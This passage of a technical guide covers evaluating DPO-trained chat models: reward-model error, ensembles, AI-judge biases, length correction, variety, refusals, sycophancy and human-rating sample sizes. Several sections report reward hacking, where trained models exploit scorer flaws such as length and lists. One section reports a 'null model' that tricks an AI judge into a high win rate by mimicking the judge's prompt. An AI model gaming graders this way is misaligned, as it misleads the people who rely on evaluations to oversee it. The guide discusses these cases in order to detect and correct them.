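| 40% | 80% | 40% | 56% | 68% |

In the first two rows, the errors don't depend on which model wrote the better answer. They shrink the new model's measured lead but don't reverse it, so the developer can compensate by using more prompts. Distinguishing a measured win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 2,400 prompts. In the last two rows, the errors favour the new model. It wins by a clear margin even though it is no better than the old one, or even worse, and using more prompts only makes the wrong result look more certain.

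The formula also provides a check on published win rates. If errors are neutral, the measured win rate can't exceed the scorer's rate of agreement with people, even if people prefer the new model every time. Frick and colleagues found that a version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with 56.6% of human votes. If it agreed with people no more often on Cai and Li's test prompts, neutral errors could not produce a win rate of 67%. Either the reward model was more accurate on those answers, which is possible if they differed more in quality, or some of its errors favoured the trained model.

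The evidence is mixed on whether a scorer's errors cancel out between models that were not trained against it. In Frick and colleagues' tests, the same Skywork model ranked 20 chat models almost exactly as people did, despite its poor record on single pairs. The newer public model in *DualEval* did much worse. When Li and colleagues ranked 18 leading models by its scores alone, the rank correlations with the matching Chatbot Arena leaderboards were 0.51 for coding, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.25 for other expert subjects. The private model's correlations were between 0.85 and 0.87. The public model had picked the right answer in 66% of pairs on those other expert subjects, so decent accuracy on pairs does not guarantee a good ranking.

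*DualEval* combines reward-model scores with results on ordinary benchmarks, whose questions have known answers, by estimating one ability for each chat model and a difficulty for each question. This raised the public reward model's correlations with the leaderboards to 0.79, 0.69 and 0.66. Everyday questions have no such benchmarks, and on these questions the rankings based on the two reward models had a correlation of only 0.25. A developer who scores open-ended answers with a weak reward model should therefore give most weight to tests with checkable answers where they exist.

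#### Why training can stop errors from cancelling

As far as anyone knows, the 18 models in *DualEval* had not trained on the public reward model's labels, so nothing pushed their answers towards its particular mistakes. DPO on a reward model's labels does push answers towards that model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model overrates confident answers, it marks them as chosen more often, and the trained model writes more of them. The reward model's errors, which had been spread over the old and new models, now mostly favour the new one, so a_new rises and a_old falls in the formula.

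Testing the reward model on the old model's answers can't detect this change. The developer also has to measure how well the reward model agrees with people when comparing the new model's answers with the old one's, and report both results separately.

### Using a second reward model or an ensemble

The obvious remedy is to add more reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much this helps, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n instead of DPO. Their reward models were small, with 0.2 to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models using the same preference data. This gave them, for each task and size, 25 reward models that should have been interchangeable.

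The 25 largest reward models for dialogue performed similarly on ordinary test pairs, averaging 69.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Each also scored its own pick higher than the other reward models did. Reward models with the same pretraining as the one that chose the answer scored it higher than those with different pretraining, at every model size. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the chat model's new answers diverged further.

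The underlying language model therefore matters when a developer chooses a second scorer. Two reward models built on the same version of Llama may share blind spots even if different groups trained them. The preference data also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their results with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on them. Judged by PaLM 2, the chat model's win rate fell as it moved away from its starting point, a sign of reward hacking that the larger reward model had partly hidden.

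An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores. When the task was summarising Reddit posts, using a single 3-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of several summaries gave an average win rate of 85.3% over the supervised model. An ensemble of five reward models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. These win rates are probably too high because they were scored by the larger reward model, which was trained on the same data. However, PaLM 2 also rated the outputs chosen by ensembles above those chosen by single reward models.

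The chat models still exploited errors that all members of an ensemble shared. In the preference data for dialogue, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the chat model's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data. Far from that data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so the ensemble appears certain even though it is wrong.

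The earlier example, in which quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, the average of k members has an error variance of ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. The second term shrinks as members join, but the first does not. The table gives the real gain in quality from picking the best of 16 answers:

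| Scorer | Real gain in quality |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.25 |
| Five with unrelated errors | 1.61 |
| Five with an error correlation of 0.6 | 1.36 |
| Unlimited number with an error correlation of 0.6 | 1.40 |
| Scorer without errors | 1.77 |

When reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, using five models gives most of the benefit of using an unlimited number, but even an unlimited number leaves most of the shortfall. Adding one reward model with different errors helps more than adding several similar ones.

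#### A stronger judge kept out of training

More recent work supports using a separate, stronger scorer that is kept out of training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans. A frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan against a checklist drawn from a published paper. During development, Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, graded the same plans, but its grades did not directly influence training.

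The frozen copy's grades rose throughout the run. Claude's grades no longer kept pace from about step 120, and the researchers chose the checkpoint from step 100. The frozen copy's grades for how efficiently the plans used money and effort improved during training, while Claude's got worse.

A later study confirmed Claude's warning. Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons overall, but judged them more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps, in only 36%. The training grader had scored the trained model higher on feasibility, where the experts saw the clearest decline.

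The method was reinforcement learning, so the step numbers can't be relied on for DPO, but the same check is easy to add to a DPO project. If the labelling reward model's scores keep rising across checkpoints and an unrelated scorer's do not, the extra gain is probably over-optimisation.

### How reliable AI judges are

An AI judge can serve as that unrelated scorer. It needs no preference training, and the developer can tell it what to look for. But AI judges have their own biases. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) lists three that earlier studies documented: the order of the answers affects the verdict, length or fluent style can outweigh content, and judges favour answers from their own model family.

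#### Position bias and self-preference

Position bias is the easiest to correct. If a judge picks the first answer in 60% of pairs of equal quality, a new model whose answers always appear first can win 60% of comparisons without being any better. Showing the judge every pair in both orders brings the average back to 50%. Eisenstein and colleagues collected eight verdicts from PaLM 2 in each order and used the majority verdict. A simpler approach is to ask once in each order and record a tie if the verdict changes. The share of such ties is worth reporting, because if the verdict changes on 40% of pairs, the developer learns little about those pairs.

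Self-preference in an AI judge can create the same circularity as scoring a model with the reward model that labelled its training data. GPT-4 provided the original labels in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo is the judge in AlpacaEval 2, so a model trained on those labels has been fitted to one GPT-4 model's preferences before another scores it. Many of the win rates reported for DPO and its successors come from this combination. The comparison between two losses may still be fair, because both models had the same advantage, but the measured gain over the model before preference training could be too high. A judge from a different family than both the labeller and the models that wrote the chosen answers avoids the most direct form of this bias.

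#### Agreement with people

In Frick and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of Chatbot Arena votes, about as often as the best reward model. More capable judges don't necessarily agree with people more often on harder material. Goel and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade research plans that human experts had also graded, using the same guidelines. The three judges' majority verdict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 with the experts' consensus, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two options in each pair were equally popular overall, a kappa of 0.30 would correspond to agreement on 65% of pairs.

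The judges were more useful in aggregate. Like the experts, they rated the trained model above the starting model, as expected when many of the errors on single items cancel. Research plans are harder to assess than most chat answers, so judges and experts may agree more on everyday questions.

#### The constant answer

An AI judge can give a high score to a model that doesn't answer the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that returned the same text for every prompt. They wrote the text to imitate the structure of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misread what it was comparing. The null model reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than the 72.4% reached by the best SimPO model in Meng and colleagues' experiments.

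An ordinary DPO run is unlikely to produce such a text, which took a deliberate attack on the judge's prompt. The experiment still matters for DPO because it shows that a high win rate can come from features unrelated to answering the question. Training on an AI judge's labels also rewards any feature the judge wrongly scores as quality, though the effects are milder and harder to notice. A simple precaution is to include a constant answer and a few deliberately bad ones in every evaluation. If any of them scores well, the judge's other scores are suspect too.

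AI judges have become much more capable since 2024, but they are still biased. In 2026, Kleinkop and colleagues still described agreement with humans, robustness and systematic bias as central challenges. Citing earlier work, they add that choosing a more capable judge does not by itself remove the biases.

#### Checking the judge on the new model's answers

They also describe what they call judge drift, in which a judge that once agreed well with people stops doing so because the material it judges has changed, even if the judge itself has not. DPO can cause such a change because it is meant to alter the model's answers. A judge that passed a test on the old model's answers must therefore be tested again on the new model's.

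Kleinkop and colleagues tried to correct drifting judges by rewriting their prompts, either on a fixed schedule or when the judge's recent error passed a threshold. Each rewrite used the human ratings collected up to that point. They tested this on customer-service conversations in German and English, with two models as judges. Rewriting could restore agreement after a shift in the ratings, but the best method and timing varied. The experiment also immediately supplied an accurate human rating for every conversation turn, which a real project seldom has.

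Even a modest number of human verdicts can be more informative than a weak judge. Suppose people compare the old and new models on 200 prompts and prefer each one half the time. The human win rate then has a standard error of 3.5 points. Suppose also that a judge agrees with people on 80% of the pairs where they prefer the new model and 60% of the pairs where they prefer the old one. Alone, this judge would report a win rate of 60%. The developer can use the 200 human verdicts to correct the judge's bias and then run it on any number of further prompts, but the best combination of the two sources would only reduce the standard error to about 3.2 points. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of both kinds of pair, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points.

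## Checking how the answers changed: length, style, variety and accuracy

A 60% win rate from a reward model or an AI judge doesn't show what changed in the answers. The new model may explain things better or just write longer answers with more bullet points, which many automatic scorers rate higher. The developer can find out by running the same checks on both models, with the same prompts and settings. Length and formatting can be measured on the answers already written for scoring, while the other checks need extra prompts or repeated samples.

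| What to compare | How | Why a reward-model score may not reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Mean and median tokens per answer | The reward model may overrate long answers |
| Formatting | Share of answers with lists, headings or bold text | The reward model may overrate tidy layouts |
| Variety | Similarity among 16 answers to the same prompt | It scores each answer separately |
| Factual accuracy | Questions with known answers, plus claims checked by hand | A confident error can score as well as a fact |
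| Task ability | Benchmarks in mathematics, coding and following instructions | The scoring prompts may contain few such tasks |
| Refusals | Separate rates for harmful and harmless requests | An average over ordinary prompts hides both |
| Agreement with the user | The same question with and without a stated opinion | The reward model may itself favour agreement |

### How much of a score gain comes from length

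In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a reward gain came from longer answers. They trained the original LLaMA-7B with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (people's judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made labels). They grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and averaged the reward gain within the groups. This average excludes reward gained just by moving from shorter groups to longer ones.

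Suppose the old model writes short answers 80% of the time and long answers the rest of the time. Its short answers score 1.0 on average and its long answers score 2.0. The new model writes long answers 80% of the time and scores 0.1 higher in both groups. The mean score rises from 1.2 to 1.9, a gain of 0.7, but when the developer compares answers of similar length, the gain is only 0.1, or 14% of the total.

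| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean length after DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in the data whose longer answer won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% share for WebGPT is the least certain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model already wrote close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to gain from length. DPO lengthened the answers on all three datasets, though less than PPO did. Singhal and colleagues didn't divide up DPO's gain this way, so the percentages apply only to PPO.

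The last two rows show a mild preference for longer answers in the data becoming a strong one in the reward model. WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, but the reward model's scores closely followed length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs the models ranked most confidently, and had lost in most of the pairs they got most confidently wrong.

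Balancing the data by length sometimes helped. On Stack, the researchers removed pairs until the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer. PPO then shortened the answers from 203 to 148 tokens, and a panel of AI judges preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the model trained on balanced data lost to standard PPO.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was somewhat longer than the starting model's usual answers. The AI judges preferred these models to the starting models about as often as they preferred models trained with standard PPO to the starting models: 56% of the time compared with 58% for standard PPO on WebGPT, 59% compared with 58% on Stack, and 64% compared with 63% on RLCD.

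Another comparison on WebGPT shows that the judges did not simply favour longer answers. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptive answers.

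### Why DPO's answers outgrow its training data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO models write much longer answers than the chosen ones in their training data. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, where chosen answers average 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, and on Reddit summaries, where the averages are 38 and 35. The DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and models with a lower beta wrote longer answers.

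The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the DPO model had written. A developer who checked for length bias only on held-out preference pairs would therefore have found almost none.

On the dialogue data, the answers nearly doubled in length within the first 10% of an epoch. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, and further training increased only length and divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's bias towards long answers explains the early peak. A developer who uses an AI judge to choose a checkpoint should therefore plot answer length beside the win rate.

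Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters in their 2024 experiments on over-optimisation. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the larger two, and more in models that had moved less from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited room to change, relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected answers. An 8-billion-parameter model may rely less on length, but they tested no model that large.

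### Penalising length in the loss

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts a small cost α from the reward for every token in an answer. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before, and the loss gains one term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big( \hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-) + \alpha\big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big) \Big)$$

Here r̂ is the implicit reward and |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. If the chosen answer is longer, the new term accounts for part of the preference, so the pair has less influence on training. Ordinary DPO gives every pair a starting weight of 0.5. With α at 0.01, the starting weight is 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

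With this term, the answers stayed much closer to their length before DPO. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so a similar win rate with shorter ones suggests that the content improved somewhat. After two epochs of training on dialogue, the length-regularised model had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

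Park and colleagues also compared models whose answers had the same average length. The regularised models had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. But the ordinary DPO models in this comparison used a beta of 0.5, which kept every aspect of their answers close to the reference model. A model can therefore improve without writing more, though part of the regularised models' advantage may come from their lower beta.

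The length term did not remove over-optimisation. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' tests on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell as divergence increased, and the decline may have been worse than without the term. At low divergence, the regularised model did worse than ordinary DPO. Length is therefore only one of the features that DPO can exploit, and a model can be over-optimised even if its answer lengths stay steady.

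SimPO's averaging over tokens is another way to counter length bias. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how DPO computes an answer's likelihood, to separate a preference for verbosity from other preferences. It reports better results than existing methods, with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Developers can change the loss to alter what a model learns, or they can correct for answer length when they evaluate the trained model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed why AlpacaEval 2 needed such a correction. A GPT-4 model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3% when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible and 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

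Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For each prompt x, it models the log-odds that the judge prefers the new model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{new wins})}{P(\text{old wins})} = \theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x$$

The first term, θ, is the new model's general advantage. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts. The tanh function makes very large differences count for little more than moderate ones. φ is the estimated effect of length on the judge. The last term adjusts for how hard the prompt is. After the regression estimates these values, the method sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted win rates over all prompts.

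Suppose the new model's raw win rate is 60%, which is 0.41 in log-odds. If its answers are typically one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.5, length contributes 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.38. Subtracting this leaves log-odds of 0.03, or a corrected win rate of 51%, so length accounts for nearly all of the lead.

On AlpacaEval 2, the correction narrowed the gap between the concise and detailed versions of the GPT-4 model to 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The correction lowered the scores of models trained with DPO and KTO:

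| Model | Length relative to the baseline's answers | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral with DPO and best-of-16 | 28% longer | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Mistral with KTO | 23% longer | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32% shorter | 29.0% | 40.4% |

The correction can also favour short answers too much. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and raised it to 25.9%. The published benchmark penalises large values of φ, which reduced this to 12.2%.

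### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies the same idea to people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Its regression estimates a strength for each model, as the Bradley-Terry model does, and adds terms for the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold text. It divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so the gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts as much larger than the gap between 500 and 520.

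Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If each coefficient describes a change of one standard deviation, that much extra length is worth about 43 Arena points. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the best DPO model beat its starting model by less than that, 38 points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore came from the length of the answers that contained them.

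Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Later versions control for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for how long answers take to load.

### When the longer answer is better

Both corrections are meant to remove the effect of length, but an answer can be longer because it says more. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and gives the example of a model working through the steps of a reasoning question. This makes the answer longer and may also make it more accurate.

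Correcting for length can remove a real improvement in quality. Suppose the new model adds a necessary safety warning on half the prompts and answers the other half exactly as before. People prefer the longer answers 80% of the time, because of the warning, and are evenly split on the rest, so the raw win rate is 65%. Because the new model leads only where its answers are longer, the regression attributes the whole lead to length, and the corrected win rate is about 50%. The result would be the same if the extra text were padding that people happened to like, because the lengths and preferences in the data would be identical.

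Singhal and colleagues' published examples include both kinds of change. When asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper and plastic cups before PPO and, correctly, iron and aluminium nails afterwards, with a paragraph of explanation. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it gave one sentence about muscle memory before PPO and a long paragraph afterwards, which concluded that not rolling out was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

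The developer should therefore report both the raw and corrected win rates. If the model leads on both, length probably doesn't fully explain its lead. If it leads only on the raw rate, someone has to read the pairs with the largest differences in length and decide whether the extra text is correct and useful.

Another test is to give both models the same word limit and compare them again. However, *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) finds that asking a model for one stylistic trait also shifts others, so a model told to be brief may also seem less expert.

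### A verbose model that people disliked

A reinforcement learning experiment shows how far people and an AI judge can disagree about a verbose model. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, which compares several answers to each prompt and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. They trained one version with rewards from GRM-Llama-3B, a general reward model, and another with rewards from PrefBERT, a small scorer they had built. GPT-4 and human raters scored the answers from 1 to 5 on the same criteria, including conciseness.

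| Model | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before GRPO | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| After GRPO with GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| After GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 4.13 | 3.61 | 220 |

GPT-4 rated the model trained with GRM-Llama-3B highest of all the trained models, but people rated it well below the starting model. Only one of the seven models they rated scored lower. During training, its reward had risen along with answer length, and by step 60 it was writing up to the 1,024-token limit. Plotting answer length would have revealed the problem before anyone rated an answer.

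The human ratings have weaknesses. Four of the researchers rated the answers to 150 prompts themselves, and they had an interest in PrefBERT doing well. The models' names were hidden from them, but a 710-word answer is easy to recognise. The token limit probably also cut off some answers, which may be why the raters found them incomplete as well as too long.

More formatting did not have the same effect as more length. The model trained with PrefBERT used structured formatting in 81% of its answers, up from 29% for the starting model, and it had the highest human rating of the 3-billion-parameter models. The raters often found structured answers easier to read. An increase in lists is therefore a reason to read the answers, but it does not by itself show that they got worse.

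### Variety across repeated answers

A reward model scores one answer at a time, so its average doesn't fall if the chat model starts giving everyone the same answer. Suppose the reference model gives two good answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. In the ideal solution with beta at 0.1, the favoured answer's share rises to 73%. With beta at 0.01, it rises to more than 99.9%. The average score rises by less than 0.05 in the second case, but users see almost no variety. Losing variety matters for brainstorming and fiction, and for any project that samples several answers and keeps the best.

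Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared how PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO affect several qualities, including variety. They started with the original LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. To measure variety, they generated 16 answers to each prompt, compared their meaning and wording, and checked whether one answer implied another.

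Every method except ORPO reduced variety in meaning compared with supervised fine-tuning. When Janiak and colleagues averaged all three of their variety measures, the methods differed little, so the size of the loss depends on what counts as a different answer. ORPO's inventors, by contrast, found that it gives less varied answers than DPO. The results may disagree because ORPO's inventors trained from base models, whereas Janiak and colleagues started from a fine-tuned one.

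Raising the sampling temperature may recover some of the lost variety without retraining. Going from 0.1 to 1.0 made every model's answers more varied but less concise, with no decline in factual accuracy. The developer should measure variety at the temperature the deployed model will use.

### Factual accuracy

Janiak and colleagues found that the methods were about equally factual on prompts like those in training. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and KTO were the most factual. Llama 3.1 70B judged most of these results by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

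Their definition of factuality included completeness as well as accuracy. DPO and KTO models often wrote less concise answers than the fine-tuned model, so some of their advantage may come from covering more points. On summaries, where a separate classifier looked for unsupported claims, the DPO and KTO models were unusually concise, so greater length can't explain their results there.

Longer answers also make accuracy harder to summarise in one number. If the old model makes 10 claims per answer and 90% are correct, each answer contains one error on average. If the new model makes 20 claims and 92% are correct, it is more accurate per claim but makes 1.6 errors per answer. A developer who checks claims by hand should report both accuracy per claim and errors per answer, along with accuracy on questions that have short, known answers.

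AI judges are a poor substitute for these checks. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between judges' preferences and progress on more concrete measures of alignment.

### Refusals

A model can become safer by refusing more harmful requests, or less useful by refusing harmless ones, so the two refusal rates need separate tests. Janiak and colleagues measured both. The table shows how often each model, at temperature 1.0, gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request. Only the first of the three sets of requests resembled the training data.

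| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

All four methods looked reasonably safe on prompts like the training data, but KTO and ORPO did much worse on the other two sets. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the difference. The DPO model wrongly refused at most 2.2% of the time on any set, so its low rates of unsafe answers did not come from refusing everything. People agreed with 98.4% of the AI judge's safety verdicts in a sample.

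DPO improved safety in Janiak and colleagues' study but reduced it in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, probably because the training pairs differed. Each of Janiak and colleagues' safety pairs contained one safe and one unsafe answer, whereas most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals. The starting model in Janiak and colleagues' study also had no safety training, so it had more room to improve than a current chat model would.

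### General ability

Chat training can improve or damage other skills. In experiments with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Pan and colleagues found that DPO improved mathematics, but Meng and colleagues found that it made Llama worse at mathematics, and Im and colleagues found that it lowered scores for knowledge and common sense.

AI-judged chat scores rose in all of these experiments, so a higher chat score is not evidence that a model kept its other abilities. If those abilities declined, a lower learning rate is worth trying before a new loss function or new data, because it protected Llama's mathematical ability under SimPO.

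Comparing the old and new models question by question makes small changes in a benchmark score easier to interpret. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the new model gets 60 right that the old one got wrong, and 80 wrong that the old one got right. Its accuracy has fallen by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(60 + 80)/1,000, or 1.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of about 2 points if both models get roughly half the questions right. Reading some of the 80 new failures can show whether the model lost an ability or only changed its answer format.

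### Agreement with the user's stated view

To test for sycophancy, the developer can ask each factual question three times: once neutrally, once with the user stating the correct answer, and once with the user stating a wrong one. If the old model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly in the neutral version, and still answers 135 of those correctly when the user states a wrong answer, it switches from right to wrong on 10% of them. If the new model also answers 150 correctly in the neutral version, but only 105 of those when the user states a wrong answer, the rate rises to 30% even though neutral accuracy hasn't changed.

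The version with the correct answer is a control. A model is following the user if its accuracy rises when the user is right and falls when the user is wrong. If its accuracy falls in both cases, the extra text may just be distracting it.

This check is worthwhile because sycophancy can rise even when nobody intended to reward agreement, as it did after Olmo 3 7B's DPO training. Ordinary scoring prompts seldom state a wrong opinion, so the average reward-model score on them could rise without showing that the model had become more sycophantic.

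## Comparing the models with human raters

The developer's last test is to ask people which model's answers they prefer. This takes many votes because gains from DPO are often small. In the Arena experiment, the best of the nine DPO models had an expected win rate of only about 55% against its starting model.

### Designing the comparison

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, one from each model, without knowing which model wrote which. The answers appear in random order for each pair, so that a habit of choosing the first one favours neither model. The prompts should resemble real use. If the automatic scoring used the same prompts, the developer can compare the raters' votes with the scores on the same answers. The raters should resemble the model's users and have no stake in the result.

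*Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a way to collect human ratings at scale. Annotators first score each answer from 1 to 5 and can label common faults. They then choose among five options: either answer is much better, either is slightly better, or the two are tied. One evaluation uses 800 samples and about 65 annotators. Treating slight and strong preferences the same did not change the models' ranking, but the finer scale made annotators more confident.

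Without a tie option, raters have to guess when they see no difference, which adds noise. The developer can split ties evenly between the models or leave them out. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, the win rate is 55% if ties are split and 57% if they are left out, so the developer should report all three counts. A "both fail" option is also useful because it separates ties between two bad answers from ties between two good ones.

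Raters should be asked about correctness separately, because people can prefer a wrong answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%. An AI judge assigned those scores, so some of the mismatches may be the judge's errors. Raters who check correctness need a reference answer or time to look things up, and a "can't tell" option.

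Having several people rate the same pairs shows how much they disagree, but these extra votes add less information than votes on new prompts. If votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 800 votes spread evenly over 160 prompts provide only about as much information as 360 independent votes. It is more efficient to collect one vote on most prompts and three to five on a shared subset of perhaps 100.

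Similar prompts cause the same problem. *AD4EDU* (2026) used AI judges to compare a supervised and a DPO-trained version of an 8-billion-parameter model that describes lecture videos. The sample contained 150 moments, many from the same lectures. One judge's 95% interval for the supervised version's win rate ran from 39% to 71%, about twice as wide as 150 independent comparisons would give. Human votes on prompts from a few conversations or templates would be similarly uncertain.

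### How many votes to collect

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of decisive votes, meaning votes that are not ties. If the true win rate is 0.5 + δ, the number needed is:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here α is the significance level, the risk of finding a difference between two equally good models. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. For 5% significance and 80% power, the two z values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84. Telling a 55% win rate from 50% therefore takes about 7.85/(4 × 0.05²) = 785 decisive votes.

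| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |

Halving a model's lead quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it, so large leads need few votes. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges in medicine, calculates that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power takes 114 observations. If raters call 30% of pairs ties, collecting 785 decisive votes takes about 1,120 comparisons.

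Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and using its win rate to estimate how many more are needed. In one of Lee's examples, a pilot win rate of 56% from 50 votes implies that about 731 votes are needed for 90% power. But the pilot's 95% interval is roughly 42% to 70%, so the estimate could be far off. It is safer to decide in advance what win rate would justify releasing the new model, and to use the pilot to find confusing instructions and estimate the share of ties. The developer should also set the number of votes beforehand, since stopping as soon as a result looks significant produces more false positives.

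An inconclusive result does not show that two models are equally good. With 150 decisive votes, a study has 80% power to detect a preference only if the true win rate is about 61% or higher. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a human check of this size on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper presents the check as a supplement to automatic scores and does not claim that it has enough power for a firm conclusion.

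Choosing prompts on which the models clearly differ can reduce the number of votes needed to compare them. Lee found that preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks. But a result on selected prompts may not hold for the full range of users' requests.

### How much raters disagree

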